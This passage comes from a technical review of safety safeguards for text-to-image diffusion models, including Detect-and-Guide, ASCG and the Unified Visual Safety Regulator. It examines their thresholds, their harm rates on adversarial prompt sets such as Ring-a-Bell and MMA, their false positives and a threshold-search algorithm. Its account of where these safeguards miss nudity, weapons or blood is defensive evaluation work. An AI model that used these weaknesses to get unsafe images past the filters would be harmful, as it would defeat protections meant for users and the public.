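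If the method scales each map on its own, as the formula implies, training can't completely fix this, because the target for a safe image is zero everywhere but the scaled map always contains a 1. At most, training can narrow the peak until very few locations score high.

Li and colleagues report that the map for something like "a nude wall" contains only a few values above 0.5, and they propose using this as a test for the concept's absence. A few high values give a small area, so the regulation stays weak. But a distant nude figure also produces only a few high values, so the test can't distinguish a small instance of the concept from none at all. Li and colleagues report no hit rate or false-positive rate for the test.

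The supplement adds another rule, which sets the strength to zero for any step where 80 percent or more of the picture scores at least 0.01. This deals with the early steps, when the map covers nearly everything. It doesn't help when the map of a harmless picture has a small, sharp peak. It could also switch the safeguard off when an unsafe concept fills the frame, as in a close-up of a body or a scene drenched in blood.

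The results on harmless prompts suggest that Detect-and-Guide often changes images that don't need changing. A safeguard that left every harmless image unchanged would have an FID of zero against the unprotected model. On 1,000 MS-COCO prompts, Detect-and-Guide scored 23.7, about the same as Safe Latent Diffusion's Weak configuration at 23.3. But it removed far more nudity, leaving 86 detections on the I2P prompts, compared with 856 for Weak.

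Kil, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ASCG*, keep the information that min-max scaling throws away. They train a classifier on noisy latents and trace its decision back to the locations that caused it, which gives a score map. Before drawing any mask, they average the map and compare the average $\bar s$ with its usual value and spread in the training set:

$$\bar P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar s - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

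Here $\Phi$ converts a distance in standard deviations into a share of the bell curve. Guidance switches on only if $\bar P$ exceeds 0.1. Every picture is compared with the same training average and standard deviation, so a weak attention map gets a low score. If the training average were 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.10, a picture whose map averages 0.24 would get 0.66 and trigger guidance, while one averaging 0.02 would get 0.04 and be left unchanged.

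Kil and colleagues tested this only on nudity. With Ring-a-Bell prompts, their judge, a vision-language model, found full nudity in 21.5 percent of images with the mask alone and in 8.9 percent with both the mask and the trigger. This is odd, because a trigger can only remove guidance. The percentages are consistent with a set of 79 images, in which case the difference would be ten images. The comparison includes no harmless prompts, where a trigger should help most.

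Averaging over the whole picture also brings back the problem of object size, because a small weapon barely changes the average. A new concept would need its own classifier and its own $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The threshold of 0.1 might then work for the new concept, but only because the developer had refitted the scale on which it is measured.

### Uneven results within nudity

Li and colleagues generated four images for each prompt in three sets: the sexual prompts from I2P, 439 Ring-a-Bell prompts, and 1,000 prompts from MMA, an attack that replaces sensitive words. Total detections fell from 1,070 to 86 on I2P, from 3,279 to 389 on Ring-a-Bell, and from 2,732 to 612 on MMA.

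The printed MMA row swaps two numbers, giving 127 as the total and 612 as the count for buttocks. The counts for the five body parts add up to 612 only if buttocks is 127, and a total of 612 matches the printed erase rate of 77.60 percent.

The counts for separate body parts show how one trained map and one pair of cut-offs perform across the varieties of a single concept. The table gives detections before and after, with the relative drop.

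| NudeNet class | I2P | Ring-a-Bell | MMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female chest | 838 → 47 (94%) | 2,496 → 206 (92%) | 1,544 → 185 (88%) |
| Male chest | 91 → 32 (65%) | 266 → 166 (38%) | 301 → 183 (39%) |
| Buttocks | 83 → 1 (99%) | 115 → 10 (91%) | 413 → 127 (69%) |
| Female genitalia | 54 → 1 (98%) | 342 → 7 (98%) | 83 → 4 (95%) |
| Male genitalia | 4 → 5 | 60 → 0 (100%) | 391 → 113 (71%) |
| All | 1,070 → 86 (92%) | 3,279 → 389 (88%) | 2,732 → 612 (78%) |

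Bare male chests remain after regulation far more often than bare female ones on all three sets. On Ring-a-Bell, male chests make up 8 percent of the detections before regulation and 43 percent after it. The trained vectors may respond less to male chests, perhaps because of what the five unsafe training images contained. Or the guidance may work as intended and dress the figures in ways that still leave a male chest bare, which many people would not call nudity. The detections don't show which explanation is right, but they do show that the overall erase rate can be high even when the safeguard mostly misses one variety of the concept.

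Adversarial wording also hurts Detect-and-Guide less than it hurts the other methods that only steer generation. This makes sense because the detector uses its own trained vectors, not the user's words. SEGA's erase rate was 67 percent on Ring-a-Bell and 65 percent on MMA, and Safe Latent Diffusion's Strong configuration reached 43 and 48 percent. Several retraining methods did better than Detect-and-Guide on MMA, including ESD at 98 percent and MACE at 99 percent.

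Li and colleagues sort the remaining nudity by when it forms. In easy cases it appears late. For example, a nude in a painting on a gallery wall takes shape after the visitor standing in front of it. Detect-and-Guide then has time to act, provided the guidance strength suits the figure's size. The hard cases are memorised images, which settle during the five steps before guidance starts, so even a correct map comes too late and moving either cut-off would not help.

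### Blood, weapons and Snoopy

The main paper tests only sexual content. The supplement extends the method to blood, weapons and the cartoon dog Snoopy, with about three labelled images per concept, but it presents the results only as example pictures, without erase rates, overlaps or false-positive rates. The pictures make it plausible that the training works for more than nudity, but they can't show that the values 0.01 and 0.5 suit the other concepts equally well.

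In one example, Detect-and-Guide removes nudity, blood and weapons together from a violent scene. It computes a map for each concept and keeps the highest score at every location. Min-max scaling could make this method highlight harmless areas, because even the map for an absent concept is scaled to a peak of 1. If each absent concept left 1 percent of a harmless picture above 0.5, and these areas didn't overlap, three concepts would highlight 3 percent of the picture and ten would highlight 10 percent. A safeguard for many concepts would therefore need a better test for absence than a safeguard for one.

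### Reducing unsafe attention without a mask

Introspective attention modulation, a July 2026 method for FLUX models, learns a representation of unsafe content and, during generation, penalises attention that matches it. The model's attention then shifts towards other parts of the prompt and picture. Because the method has no localization threshold, a knife that scores just below 0.5 would still receive some correction.

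A developer must still decide how strongly to correct the image. One weight sets the size of the penalty, and a ratio balances the correction against staying close to the original output. In tests, stronger settings removed more nudity. If attention matches the learned representation of weapons more weakly than that of nudity, the same weight will correct weapons less, much as a fixed threshold would miss more of them. Detect-and-Guide reports detailed measurements for nudity, but its main evidence for violence, self-harm, shocking content and illegal activity is a set of example pictures, so it is unclear whether one weight suits them all.

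## Six concepts and six thresholds in the Unified Visual Safety Regulator

The Unified Visual Safety Regulator (UVR) also runs on FLUX models, but it draws a mask and gives each concept its own localization threshold. All six concepts share one scoring formula, yet the thresholds that Yang and colleagues published range from 0.3 for weapons to 0.6 for nudity. They report scores for only two of the six concepts, so there is little evidence on why the thresholds differ.

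### Collecting anchors and scoring patches

Yang and colleagues collect anchors for a concept by generating images that show it and storing the feature vector, from the last denoising step, of each patch that Grounded-SAM marks. These vectors are attention outputs (weighted sums of values) from the tenth of FLUX's 38 shared-weight blocks. The team chose an intermediate block because attention patterns there looked stable.

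Two pictures gave 29 anchors for nudity and eight gave 125, which is about 15 per picture, out of 4,096 patches. Either the marked regions were very small or the code keeps only a sample of each.

During generation, UVR reads the same block and compares every patch with every anchor. The score of the patch at position $(h,w)$ is

$$s_t(h,w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{O_t(h,w)\cdot o_n}{\sqrt{D}}$$

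where $O_t(h,w)$ is the patch's vector at step $t$, $o_1$ to $o_N$ are the anchors, and $D$ is the number of entries in each vector. The patch enters the first version of the mask if its score is at least τ. A dot product is larger when two vectors point in similar directions, but also when either of them is longer, so the score mixes similarity with length.

The idea of comparing attention outputs comes from *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025). It passes words such as "dragon" or "sky" through FLUX alongside the prompt, without letting them affect the picture, and compares the words' outputs with those of the image patches. The resulting maps were sharper than cross-attention maps and beat 11 other methods at outlining objects in a standard test. This supports UVR's choice of vectors but not its fixed cut-off, because *ConceptAttention* puts the dot products through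 a softmax, which makes them relative to one another.

UVR also compares anchors from the last step with patches that may come from the first. *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) reports that in Stable Diffusion 3 the largest numbers in the feature vectors grow steadily as the noise falls, with similar results for FLUX. The finding may not carry over to UVR, because it concerns features inside the network's blocks, not attention outputs. If it does, an equally good match will score higher at a later step, so a single τ will be harder to reach at early steps. This would probably not explain differences between concepts, because the numbers hardly changed across 1,000 different prompts.

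Early scoring may also locate concepts less accurately. *SafeCtrl* (2025), which describes a safeguard for U-Net models, found that the safeguard located concepts more accurately at later, less noisy steps. Yang and colleagues act early because text has most of its influence on FLUX in the first three steps. They report precise localization at that stage, and the difference in architecture may explain the different results.

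### From flagged patches to regulation

UVR applies a softmax to the scores of the flagged patches and sums the results within each connected region of the mask to get that region's share. It then keeps the smallest set of regions whose combined share reaches a second threshold, ρ, which is 0.3 for text-to-image generation and 0.8 for editing an existing picture.

Suppose three regions hold 45, 35 and 20 percent of the total. UVR keeps only the first in text-to-image generation and the first two in editing. If a generated picture contains two guns of similar size, the mask may cover only one of them at a given step. The mask might cover the other gun at the next step, once noise has lowered the score of the first, but UVR has only a few steps to act.

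Like Detect-and-Guide's min-max scaling, the selection discards the strength of the match, so if only one patch in a harmless picture is falsely flagged, it has a share of 100 percent and is kept. UVR has no separate trigger threshold for such cases, so τ determines both whether and where to intervene.

In editing, UVR then widens the mask to include neighbouring patches. It skips this step in text-to-image generation, where Yang and colleagues expect unsafe regions to be compact.

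Regulation replaces the attention output of each masked patch $i$ with

$$O_t(i) = (1-\alpha)\sum_j \mathrm{softmax}_j(\lambda_{ij}\,m_{ij})\,v_j + \alpha\,\epsilon$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is the raw match between patch $i$ and element $j$, $v_j$ is the value that $j$ passes on, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. A $\lambda$ below 1 weakens strong matches with the prompt or the reference picture. In editing, $\lambda$ is 0.2 in the core of the mask and 0.4 in the added margin, so a raw match of 5 in the core becomes 1. UVR also slightly strengthens attention to the unmasked parts of the new picture, with a $\lambda$ of 1.05.

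In text-to-image generation, the method relies mainly on noise. Yang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.999, which removes almost all of a masked patch's attention output. They add the noise only during the first few of the 28 steps. The model then treats the damaged area as ordinary noise and fills it in from its surroundings.

The exact value of τ therefore matters more in UVR than in Detect-and-Guide, where a location's score also affects the strength of the correction. With UVR's nudity threshold of 0.6, a patch that scores 0.59 keeps its content, and one that scores 0.60 loses nearly all of it.

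### Six thresholds and their harm rates

The table shows the thresholds for text-to-image generation and the harm rates without and with UVR. Pikachu is the yellow Pokémon character. The rates for Van Gogh and Taylor Swift are matched to them on the assumption that Yang and colleagues list the rates in the same order as the concepts.

| Concept | τ | Harm rate without UVR | Harm rate with UVR | Relative fall |
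|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 0.60 | 43.2% | 9.3% | 78% |
| Blood | 0.50 | 68% | 33.3% | 51% |
| Taylor Swift | 0.50 | 79.6% | 27.1% | 66% |
| Pikachu | 0.35 | 100% | 27.9% | 72% |
| Van Gogh's style | 0.35 | 68.5% | 25.6% | 63% |
| Weapon | 0.30 | 72% | 40% | 44% |

Lowering τ for any one concept should reduce harm, but across concepts, harm falls most at the highest threshold and least at the lowest. A threshold of 0.3 is therefore not strict in any absolute sense, since for weapons it still leaves more than half of the harm.

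The nudity result is better supported than the others. It comes from 1,039 adversarial prompts, which combine unsafe subjects with art styles and other modifiers that help them get past filters. NudeNet checked the images for nudity. UVR also reduced nudity by 81 percent on the sexual I2P prompts, from 207 images to 40, and by 75 and 80 percent on two smaller adversarial sets. When Yang and colleagues applied the nudity anchors unchanged to FLUX.1-schnell, a faster model distilled from the one the anchors came from, the harm rate fell from 42.9 to 14.7 percent.

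GPT-5 wrote a single set of 99 prompts for each of blood, Pikachu and weapons, with CLIP as the judge of the images. Several percentages don't correspond to a whole number of images out of 99. Pikachu's 27.9 percent, for example, would be between 27 and 28 images. For Van Gogh, the smallest sets that could produce the two harm rates are 73 images before regulation and 82 after. The image counts are therefore unclear, and a difference of a few points between two concepts may mean little.

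Yang and colleagues report a headline erase rate of 91 percent for image generation, but they define it as 1 minus the harm rate, so the unprotected model would score 57 percent on the same prompts. The harm rate fell by 78 percent relative to the unprotected model, and this is the figure to compare with the erase rates that Li and colleagues report.

### Weapons and blood fail in different ways

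Yang and colleagues removed or extended parts of UVR and measured the harm rate again, which helps distinguish faults in the mask from faults in the regulation.

| Version | Nudity | Pikachu | Blood | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 43.2% | 100% | 68% | 72% |
| Full UVR | 9.3% | 27.9% | 33.3% | 40% |
| Noise at every step | 0.8% | 19.2% | 8.3% | 35.5% |
| Without noise | 39.4% | 100% | 46.2% | 63.1% |
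| Without selecting connected regions | 19.9% | 39.2% | 45.5% | 54.8% |

Adding noise at every step cut the harm rate for blood from 33.3 to 8.3 percent. UVR was evidently finding most of the blood but stopping too soon, so changing τ would have been the wrong fix. The editing results support this, since the harm rate for blood fell from 65.9 to 1.1 percent even though localization was slightly less accurate there, at 96 percent against 99.

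For weapons, the extra noise lowered the harm rate by less than five points, perhaps because the mask often missed the weapon. Localization was indeed worse for weapons than for any other concept. The false-positive rates in the next table come from 1,000 harmless MS-COCO items.

| Concept | Accuracy, anchors | False positives, anchors | Accuracy, text attention | False positives, text attention |
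|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 98% | 6% | 93% | 5% |
| Pikachu | 99% | 4% | 97% | 1% |
| Blood | 99% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Weapon | 88% | 18% | 88% | 18% |

Yang and colleagues do not specify whether these rates are per picture or per patch. If they are per picture, UVR would alter 180 of the 1,000 harmless pictures when checking for weapons. If they are per patch, it would flag about 737 of the 4,096 patches in an average harmless picture.

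The accuracy figure is probably close to a hit rate. If it is, and if the scores are normally distributed, the average scores for weapons and harmless material are only about 2.1 standard deviations apart, compared with 3.6 for nudity and roughly 4.7 for blood. No threshold could then bring both the miss rate and the false positive rate for weapons below about 15 percent. Scores from a quite different source, attention to text, gave the same 88 percent accuracy and 18 percent false positive rate. This suggests that the difficulty lies less in the anchors than in how FLUX represents weapons, or in the test images. MS-COCO, for instance, contains many kitchen knives and scissors but hardly any blood.

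Missed weapons probably explain only part of the remaining harm rate. If UVR missed 12 percent of the pictures that would have shown a weapon, that would account for about 9 of the remaining 40 points. Some of the rest may come from masks that cover one weapon and leave another, or from a judge that still marks a picture of a soldier as showing a weapon.

The results for the version without connected regions are puzzling. According to the published formulas, selecting connected regions can only remove patches from the mask in text-to-image generation, because UVR adds no margin there. Yet harm rises for all four concepts without this selection, so masking more patches apparently protects less. The code may include a step missing from the formulas, such as filling the gaps inside a region.

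### The scores behind two of the thresholds

Yang and colleagues report the maximum score at the first denoising step for the concepts Van Gogh and Taylor Swift, both on pictures of each concept and on unrelated MS-COCO pictures.

| Anchors | Maximum on target pictures | Maximum on unrelated pictures | Midpoint | Chosen τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 0.489 | 0.221 | 0.355 | 0.35 |
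| Taylor Swift | 0.583 | 0.194 | 0.388 | 0.50 |

The two gaps overlap almost entirely. Any threshold from 0.23 to 0.48 lies above the unrelated maximum and below the target maximum for both concepts, so these scores did not require Yang and colleagues to choose different values. They chose the values by searching over harm rates and image quality, and the results do not follow one rule on the score scale. The Van Gogh threshold of 0.35 is close to the midpoint, while the Taylor Swift threshold of 0.50 is far above it.

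The maxima also can't show how many patches in a Taylor Swift picture pass 0.50, which determines the size of the mask. A painting style fills the picture, while a singer's face may fill a small part of it, so one threshold could leave very different shares of the two concepts unmasked.

If Yang and colleagues measured the false-positive rates at the published thresholds, at least some harmless MS-COCO material scores 0.6 or more against the nudity anchors, about three times the highest score that any unrelated picture reached with the Taylor Swift anchors. The high scores probably come from beach and sports photographs, which show a good deal of skin. Nudity may therefore need a high threshold partly because harmless pictures score high on it, regardless of how nude pictures score. This is an inference, since the false-positive test may also have included later steps, when scores could be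 higher.

### General and concrete concepts

Yang and colleagues attribute the different thresholds to how general each concept is. They argue that general concepts such as nudity and blood involve many visual attributes, so they tend to produce higher scores and suit thresholds of 0.5 to 0.6. Thresholds of 0.3 to 0.4 work well for more concrete concepts such as Pikachu and weapons.

The two concepts added in an appendix don't fit this explanation. Taylor Swift is a specific person, and so a very concrete concept, but she has a threshold of 0.50 and the higher of the two maximum scores. Van Gogh's style can apply to any subject and any part of a canvas, and it has a threshold of 0.35. Under the explanation, we would expect the opposite order.

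The explanation is also doubtful for weapons, which include rifles, swords and grenades and are hardly more concrete than blood. Without a way to measure generality before looking at the thresholds, one could make almost any result fit, for example by counting Taylor Swift's face, hair and clothes as many attributes and Van Gogh's brushwork as few. The paper also gives no scores for nudity, blood, Pikachu or weapons, so it is unclear whether general concepts score higher or merely ended up with higher thresholds.

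### How varied anchors can lower a score

The scoring formula offers another explanation. This one is an inference from the mathematics, not something that Yang and colleagues propose or test. An average of dot products equals one dot product with the average vector, so the score is

$$s_t(h,w) = \frac{O_t(h,w)\cdot \bar o}{\sqrt{D}}, \qquad \bar o = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} o_n$$

However many anchors UVR stores, it therefore compares each patch with a single mean anchor.

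Suppose half of the weapon anchors come from a rifle and half from a knife, and the two groups of vectors are at right angles. Each vector has length 1, and the constant $\sqrt{D}$ is left out for simplicity. A patch that matches the rifle perfectly scores 1 against the rifle anchors and 0 against the knife anchors, for an average of 0.5. If all the anchors had come from the rifle, the same patch would have scored 1.

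More generally, if the anchors all have length $L$ and the average cosine similarity between two different anchors is $c$, the length of the mean anchor is

$$|\bar o| = L\sqrt{c + \frac{1-c}{N}}$$

With 29 anchors, the mean has length $0.95L$ when $c$ is 0.9 and $0.57L$ when $c$ is 0.3. If a patch scores 0.60 in the first case, a patch with an equally long vector that is equally well aligned with the mean would score 0.36 in the second. The difference between these scores is about the same as the difference between UVR's thresholds for nudity and Pikachu.

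A shorter mean lowers the scores of safe and unsafe patches by the same factor, so a lower τ can compensate. The direction of the mean is a more serious problem. The average of a rifle and a knife may not correspond to any real weapon, so both match it imperfectly, and some harmless object may match it just as well. No choice of τ would correct this, but comparing each patch with its closest anchor instead of the average might.

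The six thresholds only partly fit this account. Weapons vary a lot and have the lowest threshold, and patches of bare skin presumably resemble each other. A style that covers both skies and faces could easily yield varied anchors. Pikachu is harder to explain because the character is mostly one shade of yellow but has a threshold of 0.35.

Yang and colleagues increased the number of pictures used to build the nudity anchors from one to eight, and the harm rate fell only from 9.4 percent to 8.9 percent. If the extra pictures had made the anchors much more varied, the scores should have dropped and, at a fixed τ, the harm rate should have risen. So nudity anchors from different pictures are probably quite alike. The same test on weapons would be more informative, but the paper doesn't include it.

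Rescaling the vectors to a common length could change this somewhat, but the published formula does not do so, and *UVR* (deng12yx, 2026), the guide to the public code, does not mention it. Even if the code did rescale each anchor, varied anchors would still average to a shorter vector than similar ones. Only rescaling the mean itself would remove the effect of its length.

### Flat image quality, changing harm

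Yang and colleagues also varied τ from 0.1 to 0.9. Image quality, measured by CLIP score, barely changed for τ between 0.3 and 0.65, while the harm rate kept falling as τ decreased. They conclude that UVR's image quality is not very sensitive to τ, and that a fixed threshold can give strong safety without exhaustive tuning for each concept.

The first half of that conclusion depends on the CLIP score, which is a coarse measure. In the tests with parts of UVR removed or extended, the CLIP score for nudity stayed between 31.30 and 31.32, while the harm rate ranged from 0.8 to 39.4 percent. A safeguard could change the clothes and faces in many harmless pictures without making them match their captions any less. An FID against the unprotected model's own output would show such changes, but Yang and colleagues don't report one. Their FID uses some other reference, since the unprotected model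 itself scores 76.8.

The CLIP score falls noticeably only for weapons, from 31.31 to 30.92. This drop of 0.39 compares with 0.03 or less for the other three concepts in the same test, and is consistent with the high false-positive rate for weapons.

Yang and colleagues use a threshold of 0.6 for nudity, even though 0.3 gives the lowest harm rate and would be the natural choice for every concept if quality were unaffected throughout the range. At 0.6, the false-positive rate for nudity is already 6 percent, and a lower threshold could only raise it.

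A fixed threshold near the top of the range would fail more clearly. The public code defaults to 0.6, with a separate preliminary threshold of 0.2 for the editing model. deng12yx advises that the threshold may need adjusting to each concept's scores. At 0.6, the harm rate for weapons would be at least the 40 percent that UVR leaves at 0.3. Image quality would look excellent for Van Gogh and Taylor Swift, but UVR would flag nothing at the first step, where their highest scores were 0.489 and 0.583.

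## How the Unified Visual Safety Regulator selects a threshold for each concept

Yang and colleagues choose UVR's thresholds with an automatic search, Algorithm 3. It generates images at many thresholds and compares image quality and harm rate across them. The search does not use the scores, so a concept's threshold depends on how its harm rate falls as the threshold is lowered.

### The search, step by step

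1. Take 17 candidate thresholds, from 0.90 down to 0.10 in steps of 0.05, and a set of "probing" prompts for the concept.
2. Generate images from these prompts with the unprotected model, and record their CLIP score and harm rate.
3. Do the same with UVR switched on, once for each candidate threshold.
4. Keep the candidates whose CLIP score is less than 0.4 below the unprotected model's.
5. Go through the kept candidates from highest to lowest, comparing each one's harm rate with the rate at the next higher threshold. Choose the first candidate whose rate is more than 6 points lower.
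6. If no candidate passes that test, choose the kept candidate with the lowest harm rate.

The threshold of 0.90 has no higher neighbour, so only the fallback in step 6 can select it. Later steps do not use the unprotected model's harm rate recorded in step 2.

The table shows two runs with invented numbers. Both concepts start at a harm rate of 70 percent, and nothing changes until the threshold drops below 0.70. To keep the table simple, both lose the same amount of quality, and the loss stays above 0.4 at every threshold below 0.30.

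| τ | CLIP loss | Harm rate, concept D | Drop, D | Harm rate, concept E | Drop, E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.00 | 70% | 0 | 70% | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.00 | 68% | 2 | 65% | 5 |
| 0.60 | 0.01 | 60% | 8 | 60% | 5 |
| 0.55 | 0.02 | 49% | 11 | 55% | 5 |
| 0.50 | 0.04 | 38% | 11 | 50% | 5 |
| 0.45 | 0.08 | 27% | 11 | 45% | 5 |
| 0.40 | 0.15 | 18% | 9 | 40% | 5 |
| 0.35 | 0.28 | 12% | 6 | 35% | 5 |
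| 0.30 | 0.45 | 8% | 4 | 30% | 5 |

For concept D, the search stops at 0.60, where the harm rate first drops by more than 6 points. That leaves 60 percent of the images harmful. A threshold of 0.35 would have left 12 percent harmful, with a quality loss well within the tolerance, but the search never tests it.

The harm rate for concept E never drops by more than 5 points at a time, so the search reaches the fallback. Step 4 has already removed thresholds of 0.30 and below, so the fallback selects 0.35, which has the lowest harm rate of the remaining candidates at 35 percent. UVR ends up protecting better against concept E than against concept D, even though it is more effective against D at every threshold of 0.55 or below.

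Nudity seems to resemble concept D, since a threshold below the chosen 0.6 would have reduced harm further while barely lowering the CLIP score. Stopping early may still protect some harmless pictures from changes that the CLIP score doesn't detect. But if that is the purpose, measuring false positives directly would be better, and the search does not do this.

A more familiar rule would keep lowering the threshold until further steps removed little harm. For concept D, once the large drops in harm had begun, that rule would continue to 0.40 and leave harm at 18 percent.

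The fallback sensibly compares measured harm rates instead of assuming that the lowest threshold is the safest. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) reports a case where that assumption fails. Its safeguard uses a trigger threshold to decide which prompts to re-encode before generation. On one of four datasets, made up of adversarial prompts with nonsense words, the share of harmful images was smallest (19 percent) at a threshold of 0.20, not at the lowest one tested. UVR's harm rates fell steadily as τ fell, but this may not hold for every concept.

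### What a drop of six points means

The test uses the same six percentage points for every concept, although their initial harm rates differ widely. Six points is 14 percent of the initial rate for nudity (43.2 percent of images) but only 6 percent of the rate for Pikachu (100 percent). A concept that starts at 6 percent or less can never pass the test, so the fallback always sets its threshold.

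The same concept, anchors and model could also get a different threshold from different probing prompts, because the search measures drops in harm in percentage points. The unprotected model produced nudity on 43 percent of the adversarial prompts but on only 24 percent of the sexual I2P prompts. On the I2P prompts, a drop has to remove a quarter of all the harm before it counts. Dividing each drop by the unprotected model's harm rate, which the search already records, would largely fix this.

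The spacing of the candidates also affects which threshold is chosen. If the steps were 0.025 instead of 0.05, each of concept D's drops could split into two drops of 5.5 points or less. The search would then skip them all and use the fallback, which would choose a threshold near 0.35. The harm rate would fall from 60 percent to about 12 percent, even though the concept and the safeguard were the same.

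Yang and colleagues say the search avoids manual tuning for each concept. This is partly true, but someone still had to choose the step size, the quality tolerance and the 6-point test. They say these values "empirically identify a stable range" of thresholds, from about 0.3 to 0.65. All six published thresholds lie in that range.

The published harm rates give a rough indication of whether the 6-point test or the fallback set a threshold. For Pikachu, the rate fell by 72 points between no safeguard and τ = 0.35. If none of the 11 steps from 0.90 to 0.35 had exceeded 6 points, they could have removed at most 66, so the 6-point test probably set Pikachu's threshold. This assumes that UVR changes almost nothing at 0.90 and that the probing prompts gave similar rates. For weapons, the rate fell by 32 points over 12 steps, an average of under 3 points a step, so either the test or the fallback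 could have chosen 0.3.

### Six pictures out of 99

Yang and colleagues do not say how many probing prompts they used. Their test sets for Pikachu, blood and weapons have 99 prompts each. If the probing sets are the same size, with one image per prompt, the drop must be at least six images to pass the test.

Chance alone can produce a difference of six images. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the relevant formulas for tests of language models, and they apply equally to harm rates. For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent prompts, and for the difference between two such rates, the standard errors are

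$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2 + \mathrm{SE}_2^2 - 2r\,\mathrm{SE}_1\mathrm{SE}_2}$$

Here $r$ is the prompt-by-prompt correlation between the two sets of results. With 99 prompts and a harm rate near 50 percent, the standard error of one rate is about 5 points. For three values of $r$, the table shows the standard error of the difference between the two rates and how often two thresholds with the same true harm rate would appear to differ by more than 6 points in the direction that stops the search.

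| Correlation $r$ | Standard error of the difference | Chance of a false stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 points | 20% |
| 0.5 | 5.0 points | 12% |
| 0.9 | 2.2 points | 0.4% |

With no correlation, the search has a one in five chance of stopping by accident at each comparison. It makes six comparisons on the way down to 0.60, so it is more likely than not to stop by accident by then, even if UVR has no effect at any of those thresholds.

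The remedy is to start every threshold's run from the same random noise for a given prompt, which requires no extra computation. Most pictures will then be nearly the same at neighbouring thresholds, so the correlation will be high. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that the variance of the difference can fall to zero when the results are perfectly correlated. This would happen here at thresholds so high that UVR flags nothing, because both runs would produce identical images. Algorithm 3 does not mention random seeds, so it is unclear whether Yang and colleagues reused the same noise.

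More prompts would also reduce the standard error. Without shared seeds, about 560 prompts would bring the standard error of the difference down to 3 points, half the drop the test is meant to detect. The published harm rates for nudity come from 1,039 prompts. If the search also used those prompts, the standard error was only about 2.2 points, and nudity's threshold is much less likely than the others to be due to chance.

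The prompts may also be less independent than the formulas require. GPT-5 wrote all 99 prompts for each of these concepts, and language models tend to repeat themselves when asked for many prompts on one subject. Miller found that when test questions come in related groups, the true standard error can be more than three times the estimate that ignores the grouping. Nobody has measured this for the UVR prompts.

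Yang and colleagues do not say whether the probing prompts differ from the test prompts. This matters because the search favours thresholds where the measured harm rate happened to be low, so if they reported results on the same images, the published harm rates would be somewhat too low. Testing on fresh prompts would remove this bias. The answer can't be found in the public code, because the file list in deng12yx's guide includes scripts for collecting anchors, generating and editing, but no threshold search script or prompt sets.

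### Did image quality limit the weapon threshold?

At a threshold of 0.3, the CLIP score for weapons is 0.39 below the unprotected model's, just inside the tolerance of 0.4. The search seems to have kept lowering the threshold until the next step would have reduced quality too much. If the harm rate falls steadily without a large drop, the fallback chooses the lowest threshold that passes the quality check, and the quality loss there would often be close to the limit.

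But the search probably didn't use the published loss of 0.39. Algorithm 3 computes the CLIP score on the probing prompts, which ask for weapons. In the published results, the unprotected model scores 31.31 for all four concepts and also on 1,000 harmless MS-COCO captions. Four different sets of prompts are very unlikely to give identical scores, so the published loss was almost certainly measured on the harmless captions. The match with the tolerance could be a coincidence, and 0.3 could just be where the first large drop occurred.

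If the search did use the probing prompts, the quality check has a basic flaw. When a user asks for a soldier with a rifle and UVR correctly removes the rifle, the CLIP score falls because the image matches the prompt less well. A tolerance of 0.4 could then exclude the most effective thresholds. The check makes sense only on harmless prompts, where any loss of quality is unwanted.

### The cost of a search

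UVR takes 25 seconds to generate an unsafe image and 21 seconds to generate a safe one on three RTX 4090 graphics cards. The unprotected model takes 19 seconds. If the search uses 99 prompts with one image per prompt, and each UVR image takes 25 seconds, testing 17 thresholds takes 11.7 hours. The unprotected images take another half an hour, for a total of about 12 hours per concept. Judging the images would add time, but the high thresholds would probably run somewhat faster because they flag little.

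Checking quality on 1,000 harmless captions at each threshold would add about 99 hours per concept. The search would have to repeat the check for every concept, because each concept has its own anchors and alters different harmless pictures.

A program could avoid part of this work by generating images from the highest threshold down and stopping at the first one that passes the 6-point test. This works because the test needs only the current threshold and the one above it. For nudity, whose threshold is 0.60, the program would generate images at 7 thresholds instead of 17. It would need all 17 only if the search ended in the fallback.

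Twelve hours per concept is acceptable for six concepts, but 50 concepts would take about 25 days. The developer would also have to repeat the search after any change that shifts the scores, such as new anchors or a new base model.

### Setting the threshold halfway between the scores

Setting the threshold from the scores would take much less computation. Yang and colleagues argue that the clear gap between scores on target pictures and on unrelated ones makes threshold selection stable, but Algorithm 3 does not use that gap. The simplest rule that does would set the threshold midway between the highest score on target pictures and the highest score on safe ones.

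This midpoint rule would leave Van Gogh's threshold almost unchanged but lower Taylor Swift's from 0.50 to 0.388, which is twice the highest score on any unrelated picture in that test. The lower threshold would mask more of each Taylor Swift picture, so it would probably have brought the harm rate below the published 27 percent, with little effect on the harmless pictures. On this limited evidence, the midpoint works as well as the search for Van Gogh and perhaps better for Taylor Swift.

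It is also fast because the published scores come from the first of 28 denoising steps, which takes less than a second. A developer could score 200 pictures in a few minutes without finishing any of them or using a judge.

The midpoint also has weaknesses because it relies on maximum scores. A maximum depends on a single extreme patch and tends to rise as the sample grows. The highest score on target pictures comes from the one that is easiest to detect, whereas a safeguard needs to catch the hard ones. If many Taylor Swift pictures peaked at 0.35, a threshold of 0.388 would miss them all at the first step, and readers could not tell this from the published maximum of 0.583. A better version would record the highest score in each picture and use the lower end of those values.

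### Fixing the false-positive rate

A developer can also decide what share of harmless pictures the safeguard may alter, say 5 percent, and set each concept's threshold to match. To do this, the developer scores many harmless pictures against that concept's anchors and records the highest score in each. The developer needs unsafe pictures and human labels of finished images only to measure afterwards how much the safeguard catches.

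The published scores are not enough to apply this rule, because they include only one maximum for each concept. They do limit how high the threshold can be, because if 5 percent of the harmless pictures must score above it, it can't be higher than the highest harmless score.

| Concept | Published τ | Midpoint | Fixed false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 0.35 | 0.355 | 0.22 or lower |
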